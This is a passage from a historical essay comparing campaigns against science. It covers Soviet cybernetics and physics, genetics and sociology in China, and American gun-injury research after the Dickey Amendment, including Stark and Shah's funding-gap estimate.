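The other evidence is mostly a lack of documents. Peters knows of no direct evidence that Stalin was involved. Santos Junior (2023), in *Análise histórica sobre a evolução da cibernética na União Soviética*, concludes that the party's top leaders did not endorse the attacks. He cites Yuri Zhdanov, the science official whom Stalin had humiliated over genetics, who later testified that Stalin did not oppose cybernetics and supported building computers. Zhdanov was well placed to know, but he had a stake in the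 matter because his own department oversaw science in those years.

Historians disagree more about who was to blame. Shilov (2014), in *Reefs of Myths*, sees campaigns of this kind as resulting from a permanent conflict between Soviet scientists and ideologists, who tolerated no rivals to their doctrine. Santos Junior, who draws on Shilov's research, puts more weight on misinformation from poor secondary sources. A. A. Krushanov (2021), in *On the History of Cybernetics in the USSR*, proposes revising the common belief that Soviet philosophers persecuted the field. A journalist and a psychologist did start the campaign, but a philosophy journal and a philosophical dictionary published two of its harshest texts.

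Yaroshevsky was an unlikely persecutor. The secret police had arrested him as a student in 1938 and tortured him into confessing to a plot to blow up a Leningrad bridge and kill Andrei Zhdanov, Yuri's father. The authorities soon released him but kept the case open until 1991. He later left Moscow to avoid having to inform on his teacher, and taught in Tajikistan for 15 years. In T-invariant's view, which relies on a book by one of his students, he believed what he wrote about cybernetics and did not write it to protect himself. If so, a man of some courage could join the campaign without being threatened, because he found cybernetics absurd and the campaign's abusive style was normal.

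Although there was no order against cybernetics itself, the party had ordered more anti-American propaganda. The August session of 1948 had also recently shown scientists what could happen to a field that lost political favor, so the librarians and editors who reacted so quickly to one newspaper article had good reason to be afraid.

### "Mathematical machines"

The Soviet government was funding computers even as the press mocked thinking machines. In January 1950, the month of the *Time* cover, it issued a secret decree setting up two rival projects to build large digital computers, one in the Academy of Sciences and one in the ministry of machine-building. At Stalin's request, the decree named the people personally responsible (Gerovitch 2001, *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*). The Academy's computer institute had started with 60 people in 1948, and by April 1952 one of its laboratories,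 under the engineer Sergei Lebedev, had almost 150. The finished machines were used mainly by the designers of nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and missile defenses.

The party gave these engineers two conflicting instructions. They were to overtake Western science, which required studying it closely, and also to criticize and destroy it. They coped by dividing Western theories into a neutral technical core and a philosophical shell. In computing, the core was calculation by "mathematical machines" and the shell was the comparison between machines and brains. The engineers kept the core and left the shell to the philosophers. This was an unusual form of boundary-work because they drew the line through their own subject and gave up part of it.

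The critics accepted the computer as a technology, which one of them called a "real scientific and technical achievement," and objected mainly to using it as a model of life, mind or society. In a secret report of 1952, Lebedev and the mathematician Mstislav Keldysh described analogies between computers and the human brain as "totally absurd." They were not writing for the public, so either they meant it or they thought the officials reading the report would expect it.

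Engineers had to maintain the separation in their choice of words. They said "storage" instead of "memory" and "data" instead of "information," and a colleague advised Lebedev to avoid "logical operations" because logic belonged to philosophy. The American engineer Claude Shannon had founded information theory with a paper called "A Mathematical Theory of Communication." Its Russian editor retitled it "The Statistical Theory of Electrical Signal Transmission" and wrote in the preface that cybernetics was a pseudoscience but that Shannon's results were important. With such prefaces, translations of Western computer literature generally came out within two years of the originals, though Wiener's own book took ten years.

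To stay politically safe, the engineers worked on problems in mathematical physics and played down the use of computers in biology, economics and sociology. Mikhail Kartsev and Nikolai Matiukhin, two engineers at the Energy Institute in Moscow who had read Wiener, argued in 1954 for wider applications. Matiukhin thought a planned economy could use computers even better than American business did. Both men spent most of their later careers on military systems.

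Military demand and secrecy had the same narrowing effect as the campaign, so it is hard to say how much the campaign contributed. In 1955 a commission recommended reserving at least 20% of the time on the Academy's main computers for unclassified science, but the commission's own defense researchers largely ignored the recommendation. The cosmonaut Georgii Grechko recalled that the bomb designers used one of the machines by day and the rocket designers by night, leaving perhaps five minutes for astronomers. A Soviet economist of the time would have struggled to get computer time even if nobody had attacked cybernetics.

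T-invariant dates the Soviet lag in information technology from these attacks, but also says that they did not affect specific technical projects. Peters, following the historian Loren Graham, sees the later stagnation of Soviet computing as part of a much longer pattern in which Russian inventors started strongly but the economy failed to develop their inventions. The campaign probably discouraged people from thinking about computers in broad terms, but it is a weak explanation for decades of industrial backwardness.

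### Rehabilitation, 1952 to 1961

The defense of cybernetics began in the military laboratories. In 1952 Anatoly Kitov, a military engineer, found a copy of Wiener's book in the secret library of the bureau that was building the ministry's computer. He decided it was serious science and told his former teacher, the mathematician Aleksei Lyapunov. Kitov drafted an article explaining cybernetics, and they recruited a third author, Sergei Sobolev, who directed the mathematical work on nuclear weapons. It is unclear how much Sobolev wrote, but his name made the article much harder to attack.

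The editors of *Voprosy filosofii* agreed to publish the article if the party gave permission. Peters suggests that they may have expected a refusal and wanted the party to take the blame. Instead, the party's science officials told Kitov and Lyapunov that the attitude to cybernetics had to change, but gradually, and that they should lecture on it first. From mid-1953 to 1955 the two men and their colleagues toured leading research institutes. Some members of the Central Committee's ideological department supported them, according to Cosmonaut's *Soviet Cybernetics* (2022). Party officials were therefore already helping to rehabilitate cybernetics when the philosophical dictionary called it a reactionary pseudoscience in 1954.

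Ernest Kolman, a veteran Bolshevik philosopher who had denounced several leading mathematicians and defended Lysenko, was a more surprising ally. In a lecture in November 1954, he reasoned that capitalists would not pay for institutes, journals and international congresses merely to discredit Soviet psychology, since propaganda was cheaper, so cybernetics must have some value. Critics had condemned the field for being American, and Kolman turned their hostility into a reason to study it.

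*Voprosy filosofii* published both Kolman's lecture and the article by Sobolev, Kitov and Lyapunov in the summer of 1955. Kolman gave cybernetics a largely invented Russian ancestry. The three mathematicians kept their language technical and presented Wiener as a critic of capitalism. They suggested that reactionaries abroad might have spread a distorted picture of cybernetics to put Soviet scientists off a useful field, which implied that its Soviet critics had been duped. Gerovitch writes in *Nautilus* that the three did not try to reconcile cybernetics with the official philosophy and simply argued that it worked. Peters finds more ideology in the text, including a reading of Wiener that made him sound like a materialist in the Soviet sense. Both descriptions fit parts of the article, and the mathematicians may have wanted the protection of both the practical and the ideological arguments.

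The first permission to publish came roughly five years after the libraries withdrew Wiener's book, and a Russian translation of it followed in 1958. In 1959 the Academy of Sciences set up a Council on Cybernetics under Aksel Berg, an engineer and admiral who had been deputy minister of defense. Wiener visited the Soviet Union in 1960. At its 1961 congress, the Communist Party named cybernetics one of the major tools for creating a communist society. The CIA's *Major Developments in the Sovbloc Cybernetics Programs in 1965* (1966) treated that congress as the point when the party made cybernetics an instrument of national policy.

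### Why it took less time than genetics

Soviet cyberneticians got a governing council in nine years, while geneticists waited about 16 years after the ban for their subject to return to the curriculum. One reason for the difference is that cybernetics had no equivalent of Lysenko. As T-invariant points out, the attacks came from outside the field, not from a rival camp within it. The journalists and philosophers who wrote them had no competing doctrine of computing and would not have taken over any laboratories. When the political mood changed, they lost little by dropping the subject, and *Voprosy filosofii* could reverse its position within two years.

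The field was also too new to purge. In 1950 the Soviet Union had no established group of people who called themselves cyberneticians, and those who could have become cyberneticians worked as mathematicians and engineers. They kept their jobs, so the later revival did not have to wait for a new generation of teachers, as the revival of genetics did. However, the harm is harder to measure because historians have no list of dismissals to count.

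Military use helped too, though at first it protected only the computers. It protected the philosophy later, when weapons mathematicians chose to defend it. The state could have had its missile calculations without rehabilitating Wiener. Cybernetics was also luckier than genetics in its timing. Stalin died less than three years after Agapov's article, and Khrushchev had no favorite whose position depended on suppressing the field. With only two cases, it is impossible to say how much each of these differences mattered, but the lack of a rival seems to explain the most about the years after 1953, when geneticists still had to contend with Lysenko.

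The word "cybernetics" had been dangerous in 1952, but researchers in other threatened fields later used it for protection. Under Berg's council, geneticists could describe their work as "biological cybernetics" while Lysenko was still powerful. Structural linguists and physiologists who rejected the official version of Pavlov's theories used it in the same way.

### Decline under official favor

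The name's success soon became a problem. By 1967 the council had sections for chemistry, psychology, transportation and justice, among many others, and there was talk of "geological" and "agricultural" cybernetics. It oversaw about 500 projects, up from 170 in 1962. Scientists seeking funds or promotion had an obvious incentive to call their work cybernetic, and administrators who wanted a larger council had little reason to object. Lyapunov, who had done much to revive the field, grew unhappy with Berg's direction and gradually lost influence.

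The founders had never agreed on a definition of cybernetics. Andrei Kolmogorov, the country's most eminent mathematician, defined the field in terms of information, while Lyapunov preferred set theory and others preferred algebraic logic. In 1962 a conference of about 1,000 specialists settled on a very broad definition, "the purposeful control of complex dynamic systems." Two years later Igor Poletaev, an information theorist, complained that cybernetics was turning into an "all-encompassing science of sciences" and losing its specific subject matter. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky used the word to mean a mess, and said "a complete cybernetics" when he put a letter in the wrong envelope.

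Official favor also changed the field's purpose. In the early 1960s its supporters hoped that computers would make economic planning more rational, and some proposed a national network linking every enterprise. The government introduced computerized management on a large scale in the 1970s, but each industrial ministry built a system incompatible with the others and kept control of its own information. Gerovitch argues that by then cybernetics had changed from a movement for reform into a fashionable vocabulary for defending existing arrangements. Peters says that by the 1970s little held the field together except its name and an interest in computer modeling. In the 1980s the name "informatics" replaced "cybernetics".

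Peters warns against calling this a failure, because nobody knows how Soviet science would have developed without cybernetics. Much of the work survived under other names, and the disciplines that the council had protected no longer needed it. Cybernetics did not survive as the general theory that the critics had attacked and the mathematicians had defended.

The same theory had faded earlier in the United States. Peters describes it as out of fashion in Western universities by 1964. In *Cybernetics and Its Interpretation in the USSR*, Krushanov notes that in the West it soon split into specialties, including control theory, computer science, robotics and artificial intelligence. Political hostility does not obviously explain the decline, since some American officials worried that the Soviet Union was taking cybernetics more seriously than they were. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr.,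 an aide to President Kennedy, warned that the Soviet commitment to it would bring "a tremendous advantage." Military funders may have preferred the specialties to the general theory, but that is conjecture. The American decline suggests that a single science of animals, machines and societies would have been hard to hold together anywhere. Soviet officials kept the name in use for at least another decade, applying it to a growing range of work that had less and less in common.

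## Comparison cases: Soviet physics, and genetics and sociology in China

Explaining why Soviet genetics was suppressed requires comparing it with fields that came through. Soviet geneticists had friends abroad, depended on the state for money and were accused of idealism, and the attacks on cybernetics seem to suggest that these features put a field at risk. But if another field had the same features and came through, they explain much less than they appear to, and studying only the fields that suffered would miss this. Social scientists call this mistake selecting on the dependent variable, which means choosing cases by their outcome and then trying to explain the outcome from them.

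Historians of suppression can easily overlook campaigns that came to nothing, because these leave only a few files, while a ban leaves decrees, dismissals and angry memoirs. Kojevnikov, in *President of Stalin's Academy* (1996), counts hundreds of smaller disputes in Soviet scholarship of the late 1940s besides the five that attracted Stalin's attention. Some did great damage, some had better effects, and many made no difference, so the ban on genetics was an extreme result.

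### Soviet physics: a conference that never met

Lenin coined the phrase "physical idealism" in a 1909 book that every Soviet student later had to read. He meant the view of some physicists that their theories did not describe a reality outside the mind. Quantum theory was an obvious target because it limits what an experimenter can know. For example, nobody can measure a particle's exact position and exact momentum at once. As Kojevnikov concedes, the critics had a point, since neither quantum theory nor relativity came with a philosophy resembling dialectical materialism.

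In April 1948 the philosopher Aleksandr Maksimov consigned Niels Bohr's philosophy to the garbage heap in *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, the newspaper that would later attack cybernetics. Pechenkin (2025), in *Ideological pressure on science in the Soviet Union*, notes that Maksimov, whose main target was relativity, objected to Bohr's interpretation of quantum mechanics but did not want to discard the theory itself.

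The quarrel was also about jobs. Moscow University's physicists resented the Academy of Sciences, whose members controlled the journals and most of the resources, and the academicians thought many of the university's professors were second-rate. The historian Gennady Gorelik wrote about this division in 1991, and Kojevnikov considers it the core of the affair. In 1944 the university had refused to elect Igor Tamm to the chair of theoretical physics that he had founded. After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, the university side saw a chance to use the same tactics.

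That November Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, and Sergei Vavilov, the Academy's president, signed a draft letter asking the party for permission to hold a national conference on idealism in physics. Vavilov had defended the new physics for decades, so his signature seems odd. According to Kojevnikov, the ministry wrote the draft and Vavilov added a phrase to bring in the Academy's physicists. Lysenko had won partly by settling the question in his own academy before Vavilov's Academy could react.

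The Central Committee's secretariat scheduled the conference for March 21 to 26, 1949. The organizing committee, under the deputy minister Aleksandr Topchiev, rehearsed it in 41 long sessions. The university side attended at least twice as often as its opponents and spoke at least three times as often. On January 28 *Pravda* denounced a group of theater critics as unpatriotic, and within days a speaker was accusing physicists of "cosmopolitanism," a charge made mostly against Jews. Yakov Frenkel, a theorist who had openly disputed dialectical materialism in 1931, could not defend himself when his own statements were quoted against him. The committee told him to rewrite his speech as self-criticism. It also complained that Vavilov's opening address was "narrative rather than militant," and he reluctantly sharpened it.

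By mid-March the committee had reserved a hall for 600 delegates, printed the invitations and drafted the resolution. The draft accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of servility to the West and Pyotr Kapitza of cosmopolitanism. It also asked for new editorial boards, and for more money and graduate students for the universities. It did not condemn relativity or quantum mechanics. In the sessions, the critics did not attack people working on the atomic bomb project.

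The conference did not take place on March 21. On April 2 Kaftanov proposed May 10 instead, this time without Vavilov's signature. A week later Dmitry Shepilov, the head of the party's propaganda department, told the secretariat that the organizers had not prepared properly and advised a postponement, without naming a new date. The secretariat agreed. In October an official archived Kaftanov's last proposals with a note that the secretariat had canceled the meeting.

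### Did the bomb save physics?

Physicists tell a story about what happened in between. Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who supervised the bomb project, suggested to its scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, that physics needed to be purged of quantum mechanics and relativity. Kurchatov replied that the bomb's design depended on both. Beria told Stalin, who in some versions said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." Stalin called the conference off.

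The evidence for the conversation is poor. One version comes from Kurchatov's deputy, Igor Golovin, who was describing an exchange between two other men. He told it to the Russian physicist Eduard Kruglyakov, and Ludwik Kowalski posted a translation of Kruglyakov's account on a physics mailing list. In the physicist Yuri Orlov's memoir *Dangerous Thoughts*, from which Kowalski also posted extracts, Kurchatov warns Stalin directly and Beria is not involved. No document supports either version. *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival history of the period, reports that Pollock's records give no explicit reason for the cancellation, and Pechenkin says the same of the documents he knows. The story is best treated as physicists' folklore that may contain some truth.

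The historian David Holloway accepted in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the bomb had protected Soviet physics, and wrote that it had also protected "a small element of civil society" under Stalin by doing so. Vizgin argued in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) that physicists deliberately used the weapons project to defend themselves in the 1940s and 1950s, and that it spared them the fate of the biologists.

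Kojevnikov rejects the story. He argues that nobody could have told a Soviet leader, even in private, that true philosophy would harm true physics. Kurchatov had not yet built a bomb and had little influence. The secretariat made the decision, and nothing in the files connects it with Beria or Stalin. Kojevnikov credits Vavilov instead. Vavilov was probably in the room when the secretariat considered Shepilov's note, because he was due to report on another matter that day. His report proposed full Academy membership for Topchiev, who had chaired the organizing committee, and this may have been part of a bargain.

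These arguments vary in strength. The missing paperwork is some evidence, but Beria could have given an instruction by telephone, and an official who had received one might well have written the same note that Shepilov wrote. Kurchatov's unproven status could support either side, because Stalin needed the physicists most in the months before the first test, which took place on August 29, 1949. Kojevnikov's alternative is also an inference, drawn from a missing signature and an agenda. He is more convincing about what was at stake. If the draft resolution is a fair guide, some leading academicians would have lost their standing at the conference, but the theories would have stayed in place. The draft is an imperfect guide, though, because Topchiev had said that the conference should be on the level of Lysenko's session, where the decisive announcement came on the last day.

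The bomb project cannot explain how physics survived the 1930s, because it did not yet exist. Vizgin himself writes that physicists had already won the argument over relativity and quantum theory in that decade, which made the later weapons work possible. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, reviewed Holloway's book for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He attributed physics' earlier survival to the courage of men such as Frenkel, Ioffe and Tamm, and to the fact that physicists had no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko among them. He agreed with Holloway about the postwar years.

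Physicists still faced public criticism while the Soviet Union was struggling to build the bomb. Time reported then that they had been left alone because the state needed them, but that *Literaturnaya Gazeta* had now begun attacking them anyway. Work on the bomb seems to have protected physicists more reliably than their ideas. Peierls writes that Jewish physicists on the project escaped the antisemitic persecution of Stalin's last months, which led Landau to remark that the atom bomb had for once proved a defensive weapon. This protection was conditional, because Beria had a list of the project's leading scientists to arrest if the tests failed.

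Soviet chemists went through a similar campaign against resonance theory, which describes molecules that no single structural formula fits. Pechenkin finds that this campaign did no considerable damage to research either, even though nobody claims that a bomb depended on resonance theory. Fields may therefore have survived such campaigns more often than the Kurchatov story suggests.

The party never banned modern physics, so the three clocks have no starting point. Physicists kept publishing on relativity and quantum mechanics and teaching them. The nearest thing to a rehabilitation was a conference on physics and philosophy about ten years later, where physicists and philosophers declared modern physics perfectly compatible with dialectical materialism. The losses were narrower than a ban. Moisei Markov tried to reconcile Bohr with materialism in an article that *Voprosy filosofii* then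 declared wrong, Ioffe resigned as director of his institute in 1950, and textbooks acquired philosophical prefaces. Pechenkin thinks the campaign also encouraged conformism and limited what physicists chose to study, a chilling effect that would not show up in a list of dismissals.

### Genetics in China: from monopoly to parity

China imported its campaign against genetics from the Soviet Union. Schneider's *Michurinist Biology in the People's Republic of China, 1948-1956* (2012) describes how Soviet friendship and cultural agencies exported Lysenko's Michurinist biology, and how China's Ministry of Agriculture spread it through translations, publications and tours by Soviet speakers. With the doctrine came the Soviet charge that Mendel's and Morgan's genetics was bourgeois idealism. Luo Tianyu, an agriculturalist and veteran Communist, led the team that ran the campaign. In 1952 the state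 gave Michurinist biology a monopoly. It publicly criticized Luo for political errors the same year, so the doctrine's victory did not depend on its chief promoter being in favor.

China had few geneticists, and most had trained in the West. C. C. Li, a population geneticist in Beijing, left the country in 1950 and made his career in Pittsburgh. Many others stayed in their universities and worked on something else. *The influence of Lysenkoism on China's genetics* (Long, 1993) emphasizes the harm this did to the country, which was building up its science while keeping some of its best-trained biologists from passing on what they knew.

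Mao Zedong reversed the policy in 1956. Lysenko had just lost the presidency of the Soviet agricultural academy, and Mao wanted China's scientists to achieve more than they had through obedience. On May 26 the party's propaganda chief, Lu Dingyi, explained the new line in a speech titled *Let a Hundred Flowers Blossom, a Hundred Schools of Thought Contend!*, in which the flowers referred to the work of artists and the schools of thought to that of scientists. Lu said that natural science had no class character and that it was wrong to call Michurin's theory socialist or Mendel's capitalist. The speech withdrew the political charge against Mendel's theory but left open which theory of heredity was correct.

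Genetics was the policy's first trial. In August 1956 the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Higher Education brought the two schools together in Qingdao for about two weeks, and officials let them argue without declaring a winner. Afterward universities could teach both. In recollections printed in the Maize Genetics Cooperation Newsletter (2012), Li, who had long since left China, says that several prominent geneticists and the Lysenkoists' leader did not attend, though he could not say why. *The 1956 Qingdao Meeting on Genetics* (Li and Kang, 2011) calls the meeting an important turning point of Chinese biology.

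Unlike the Soviet leaders, who later removed Lysenko, Mao ended the Michurinists' monopoly but left them in their posts. The change could happen quickly because nobody had to lose a job first. But geneticists could work only as long as policy allowed it, and policy changed often. The Anti-Rightist Campaign of 1957 punished many intellectuals who had spoken out when invited to, and in 1958 radicals in the universities revived the attack on "bourgeois" biology. Tan Jiazhen, who had studied in Morgan's laboratory in California, still managed to open a genetics institute at Fudan University in Shanghai in 1961.

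The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, closed the universities and stopped most research in every field. Red Guards denounced Tan, whose American training counted against him again. Because the disruption was so broad, the damage to genetics in these years is little evidence of Michurinism's effects. Some plant breeding continued because the country needed food, and Yuan Longping's team in Hunan developed hybrid rice in the early 1970s using the Mendelian genetics that the state had once banned.

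By the 1956 Qingdao meeting, four years after the monopoly of 1952, Chinese geneticists had both permission to publish and official rehabilitation. Measured only to that point, this would be one of the fastest recoveries on record, but the field took far longer to recover. Chinese geneticists founded a national society only in 1978, and dating the recovery would require separating the effects of the ban from those of ten years of general upheaval.

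### Sociology in China: 27 years without a department

Before 1949, about twenty universities in China had sociology departments, and American missionaries had founded several of these universities. Fei Xiaotong, the best-known Chinese sociologist, had studied in London under the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, and his *Peasant Life in China* (1939) described the economy of a village near Suzhou in detail. Many of his colleagues had American doctorates.

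The Chinese government abolished sociology in 1952, when it reorganized higher education on the Soviet model. The Soviet Union had no sociology departments to copy, and officials regarded sociology as a bourgeois science that could be fully replaced by historical materialism, the Marxist theory of how societies develop. The ministry closed the sociology departments under a plan that also merged and split whole universities, though a few departments lasted into 1953. No congress or public debate preceded the decision, so sociologists had no forum like the August session in which to defend themselves.

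Most of the sociologists kept a salary. Fei and Pan Guangdan moved to the Central Institute for Nationalities and studied the country's ethnic minorities, which the state wanted to classify. Others taught statistics, labor or law. Fieldwork skills survived this way, but the teachers could not train successors under the name of sociology.

In early 1957, encouraged by the same policy that had led to the Qingdao meeting, the sociologist Wu Jingchao asked in print whether sociology still had a place in the new China. Fei supported him and went back to his old village to see how people were living there. That summer, in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, the Party branded Wu, Fei, Pan and the demographer Chen Da "rightists" and treated the attempt to restore sociology as evidence of a plot to restore capitalism. This was a worse blow than the 1952 closure of the sociology departments, which had left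 the sociologists' reputations intact. Pan, Wu and Chen all died before the discipline returned.

The decision to restore sociology also came from China's leaders. In March 1979 Hu Qiaomu, the president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told a meeting in Beijing that it had been wrong to deny that sociology was a science and to ban it. On March 30 Deng Xiaoping said that China had neglected political science, law, sociology and the study of world politics for many years and had to catch up. The leadership had begun its economic reforms and wanted information about families, towns and jobs that it could not get by quoting Marx.

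Fei, then 68, became president of the new sociological association. A person who had finished a degree in 1952 was now about fifty and had not taught the subject for 27 years, so Fei and the other survivors began with short courses. In the summers of 1980 and 1981 they retrained people from philosophy, history and other fields, with help from visiting teachers such as C. K. Yang of the University of Pittsburgh. In 1981 Nankai University in Tianjin ran a year-long class for about forty students from universities around the country, and Peter Blau and Nan Lin came from the United States to teach in it. Many of its graduates later staffed the new departments. Peking University opened its sociology department in 1982.

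Sociology's foreign ties had been part of the charge against it in 1952, but in 1980 they were its main source of teachers. Emigrants were especially useful because they could lecture in Chinese and had kept up with research. The rebuilt discipline differed from the old one in that sociologists accepted Marxism as their official guide and concentrated on questions useful to planners, such as the growth of small towns, which Fei studied in Jiangsu province.

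Chinese sociologists were allowed to publish again five years after their field was abolished, but they lost that permission within months. The field was rehabilitated 27 years after its abolition. There is no agreed date for its recovery. In the mid-1980s, fewer universities taught sociology than in the late 1940s, although China had many more universities and a much larger population.

### Comparing the features

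| Field | Practical value to rulers | Rival doctrine | Size when attacked | Foreign ties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet physics | High and visible, from the bomb project | None with a leader and a program | Large, with strong institutes | Strong | No ban; some individuals harmed |
| Genetics in China | Disputed, since both schools promised better crops | Michurinist biology, backed by the state | Small | Strong | Four years of monopoly by its rival, then parity and later disruption |
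| Sociology in China | Low in rulers' eyes until 1979 | Historical materialism | About twenty departments | Strong | Abolished for 27 years |

Foreign ties were strong in all three fields, so they cannot alone explain why the fields fared differently. They gave accusers something to use, but many accounts of Soviet genetics suggest they played a larger role. Practical value is a more promising explanation, though rulers' opinion of a field's usefulness mattered more than how useful it actually was. Genetics was useful to Chinese farming in 1952, but the government preferred a doctrine whose supporters promised more. China's leaders restored sociology in 1979 because they had changed their minds about what they needed to know, not because the field had become more useful.

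Soviet physics, the field that escaped, had practical value, powerful institutions and no organized rival, and three cases are too few to show which of these protected it. Cybernetics also lacked an organized rival, and there the lack seemed to matter most, but adding it still leaves only a few cases. The cases are not independent either, so a single decision in Moscow might have changed several of the outcomes. The physics conference copied Lysenko's session, Chinese officials imported his doctrine, and China followed a Soviet model when it closed its sociology departments.

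Cases like these are better for ruling out simple rules than for establishing causes. Soviet physics faced the same ideological charges as genetics and had the same kind of foreign connections, yet it kept its laboratories. Chinese genetics shows that official rehabilitation can be reversed. Estimating how much a given feature protects a field would require many more cases, including forgotten disputes in which nobody lost a job.

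## American cases: gun injuries, online misinformation and behavioural genetics

Researchers in the United States have protections that Soviet geneticists lacked. No minister can abolish a discipline, courts can overrule federal agencies, and a scientist who loses a government grant can ask a foundation for another. Opponents have nevertheless used budgets, subpoenas, lawsuits and public pressure to seriously damage research on gun injuries and online misinformation, and to keep behavioral genetics on the defensive for decades.

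### Gun injuries: how a rule against advocacy stopped research

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, set up a branch to study violence in 1983. Its researchers studied shootings much as they studied disease, looking for risk factors that people could change. In 1993, in a CDC-funded study, Arthur Kellermann and colleagues reported that keeping a gun in the home was associated with a higher risk of homicide in that home. They compared the homes of victims with those of neighbors of the same sex, race and age range.

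Some critics objected to the comparison itself. The economist and gun-rights advocate John Lott told a House subcommittee that people in danger are more likely to buy guns, so the danger might explain both the gun and the death (*The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, 2019). He said one could use Kellermann's method to show that hospitals kill people. This is an ordinary scientific objection that researchers can answer with better data.

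The National Rifle Association (NRA), the largest gun-rights group, objected to the CDC's motives. *No Fooling* (2025), published by its lobbying arm, the NRA-ILA, sets out the case. A 1993 CDC plan proposed considering a ban on handgun sales "except in special circumstances." In 1994 Mark Rosenberg, who ran the agency's injury center, told *The Washington Post* that he wanted the public to see guns as it had come to see cigarettes, as "dirty, deadly—and banned." The next year the CDC paid for a newsletter that urged readers to picket gun manufacturers. A legislature can reasonably refuse to fund calls to picket, but the newsletter had no bearing on whether Kellermann's figures were right.

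In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, added a sentence to the federal spending bill at the NRA's urging. Under the Dickey Amendment, no money for injury prevention at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control." Congress also took $2.6 million from the injury center, which Rosenberg said in *Arkansan ushered in guns research curbs* was the amount the center had spent on firearms studies the year before. Congress later restored the money but reserved it for research on brain injuries.

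Supporters and critics of the amendment agree that it did not forbid gun research. CDC managers stopped funding such research anyway, presumably out of caution. Nobody had defined the line between reporting a finding and advocacy, so a study showing that guns in the home were dangerous might count as promoting gun control. Managers could also infer what Congress wanted from the matching budget cut, and they had other programs to protect. According to WHYY's *How the NRA worked to stifle gun violence research*, Rosenberg, who lost his job in 1999, understood the amendment as a compromise that spared the whole center from closure.

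In PolitiFact's *Spending bill's gun research line*, David Hemenway, who directs an injury research center at Harvard, said that the CDC always had some flexibility but knew that Congress would summon its officials and threaten their budget if a study reflected badly on guns. The CDC's managers had a more explicit warning than the Soviet librarians who withdrew Wiener's book. Dickey later regretted the result. "It wasn't necessary that all research stop," he told NPR in 2015. Mother Jones' *The Scientist Whose Gun Research Terrified the NRA* repeats an estimate by the gun-control group Everytown that CDC funding for the subject fell by 96% between 1996 and 2012.

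By 2011 Congress had extended similar wording to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund most American medical research. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research agency, kept funding work on guns and crime throughout. A criminologist could therefore still get federal money to study shootings when an epidemiologist could not.

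After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, President Obama directed federal health agencies to study the causes of gun violence. The NIH responded, but *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts only three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury in the next few years. In March 2018 Congress explained, in a report attached to a spending bill, that the amendment did not bar research on causes. It provided no money for such research until the 2020 budget, which included $25 million split equally between the CDC and the NIH, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *New Federal Budget to Fund Gun Violence Research* (2019). The president's endorsement of the research came 17 years after the amendment, Congress's came 22 years after, and dedicated funding took about 24 years.

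### Measuring the shortfall

The best-known estimate of how little gun research the country was doing comes from Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes of Death*. They took 30 leading causes of death and recorded three figures for each: the US death rate between 2004 and 2014, the number of papers in the medical database MEDLINE, and the federal research money awarded, both between 2004 and 2015. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

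log(papers) = a + b × log(death rate)

They fitted a second line using funding instead of papers. The lines show how many papers and how much funding one would expect for a cause of death given its death toll, based on the pattern across the other causes. A cause far below a line gets much less than expected.

Gun violence research received far less money and produced far fewer papers than predicted from the death rate. Agencies had awarded $22 million, 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion, and the database held 1,738 papers, 4.5% of the predicted 38,897. Relative to its death rate, gun violence had the fewest papers of any cause of death and the least funding of any except falls.

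The comparison can't show how much of the gap the Dickey Amendment caused. Stark and Shah studied only one period, beginning eight years after the amendment, so they had no earlier figures for comparison. Falls had an even larger funding gap although Congress had never restricted research on them, and the two researchers acknowledge that injuries in general attract little support. They also matched causes of death to database terms by hand, which could have introduced errors. They said sepsis killed about as many people as guns but received over 100 times the funding, a comparison that angered critics, according to The Trace's *Young scientist compared gun deaths to other leading causes* (2017). The sepsis comparison is one of the weaker ones, because doctors often record another disease as the underlying cause when a patient dies of sepsis.

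Lott also argued that death rates are a poor guide to spending, because a dollar may save more lives in a drug trial than in a survey of gun owners. His other objection was that a medical database covers nearly everything written on cancer but misses much of what economists and criminologists write about guns. Both points are sound and suggest that the true gap was smaller than the headline figures, but they do not obviously account for a gap of that size.

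He also denied that research had declined at all. By his count, the number of medical papers on firearms stayed roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, while the number on all subjects rose by 133%, so the share on firearms fell by about 57%. That is close to the 60% fall from 1996 to 2010 reported by Mayors Against Illegal Guns, the gun-control group Lott was trying to rebut. The dispute is therefore about whether firearms research should have grown with the rest of medicine.

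*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, which searched several databases, did find a decline. It lasted about ten years from the late 1990s or early 2000s and appeared in the social sciences as well as in medicine. Since the CDC had never been the main funder of social science, either the fear had spread to researchers it did not fund or something else had reduced interest in guns. One possible cause is the sharp fall in the murder rate in the 1990s.

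Private donors eventually replaced some of the federal money. Lott reports that a group of foundations called the Fund for a Safer Future had raised $16 million by the autumn of 2013, and that papers multiplied soon afterward, before new federal grants could have had much effect. But some of the fund's money went to promoting stricter gun laws, which gave new support to the NRA's charge that researchers were campaigners.

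### Money without grants, 2025 and 2026

According to Lin and colleagues, between 2020 and 2022 the NIH spent an average of $33.5 million a year on firearm injury research and the CDC an average of $16.3 million. *Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research* (Poitras, 2024) describes a Yale study that linked the renewed funding to a rise in research.

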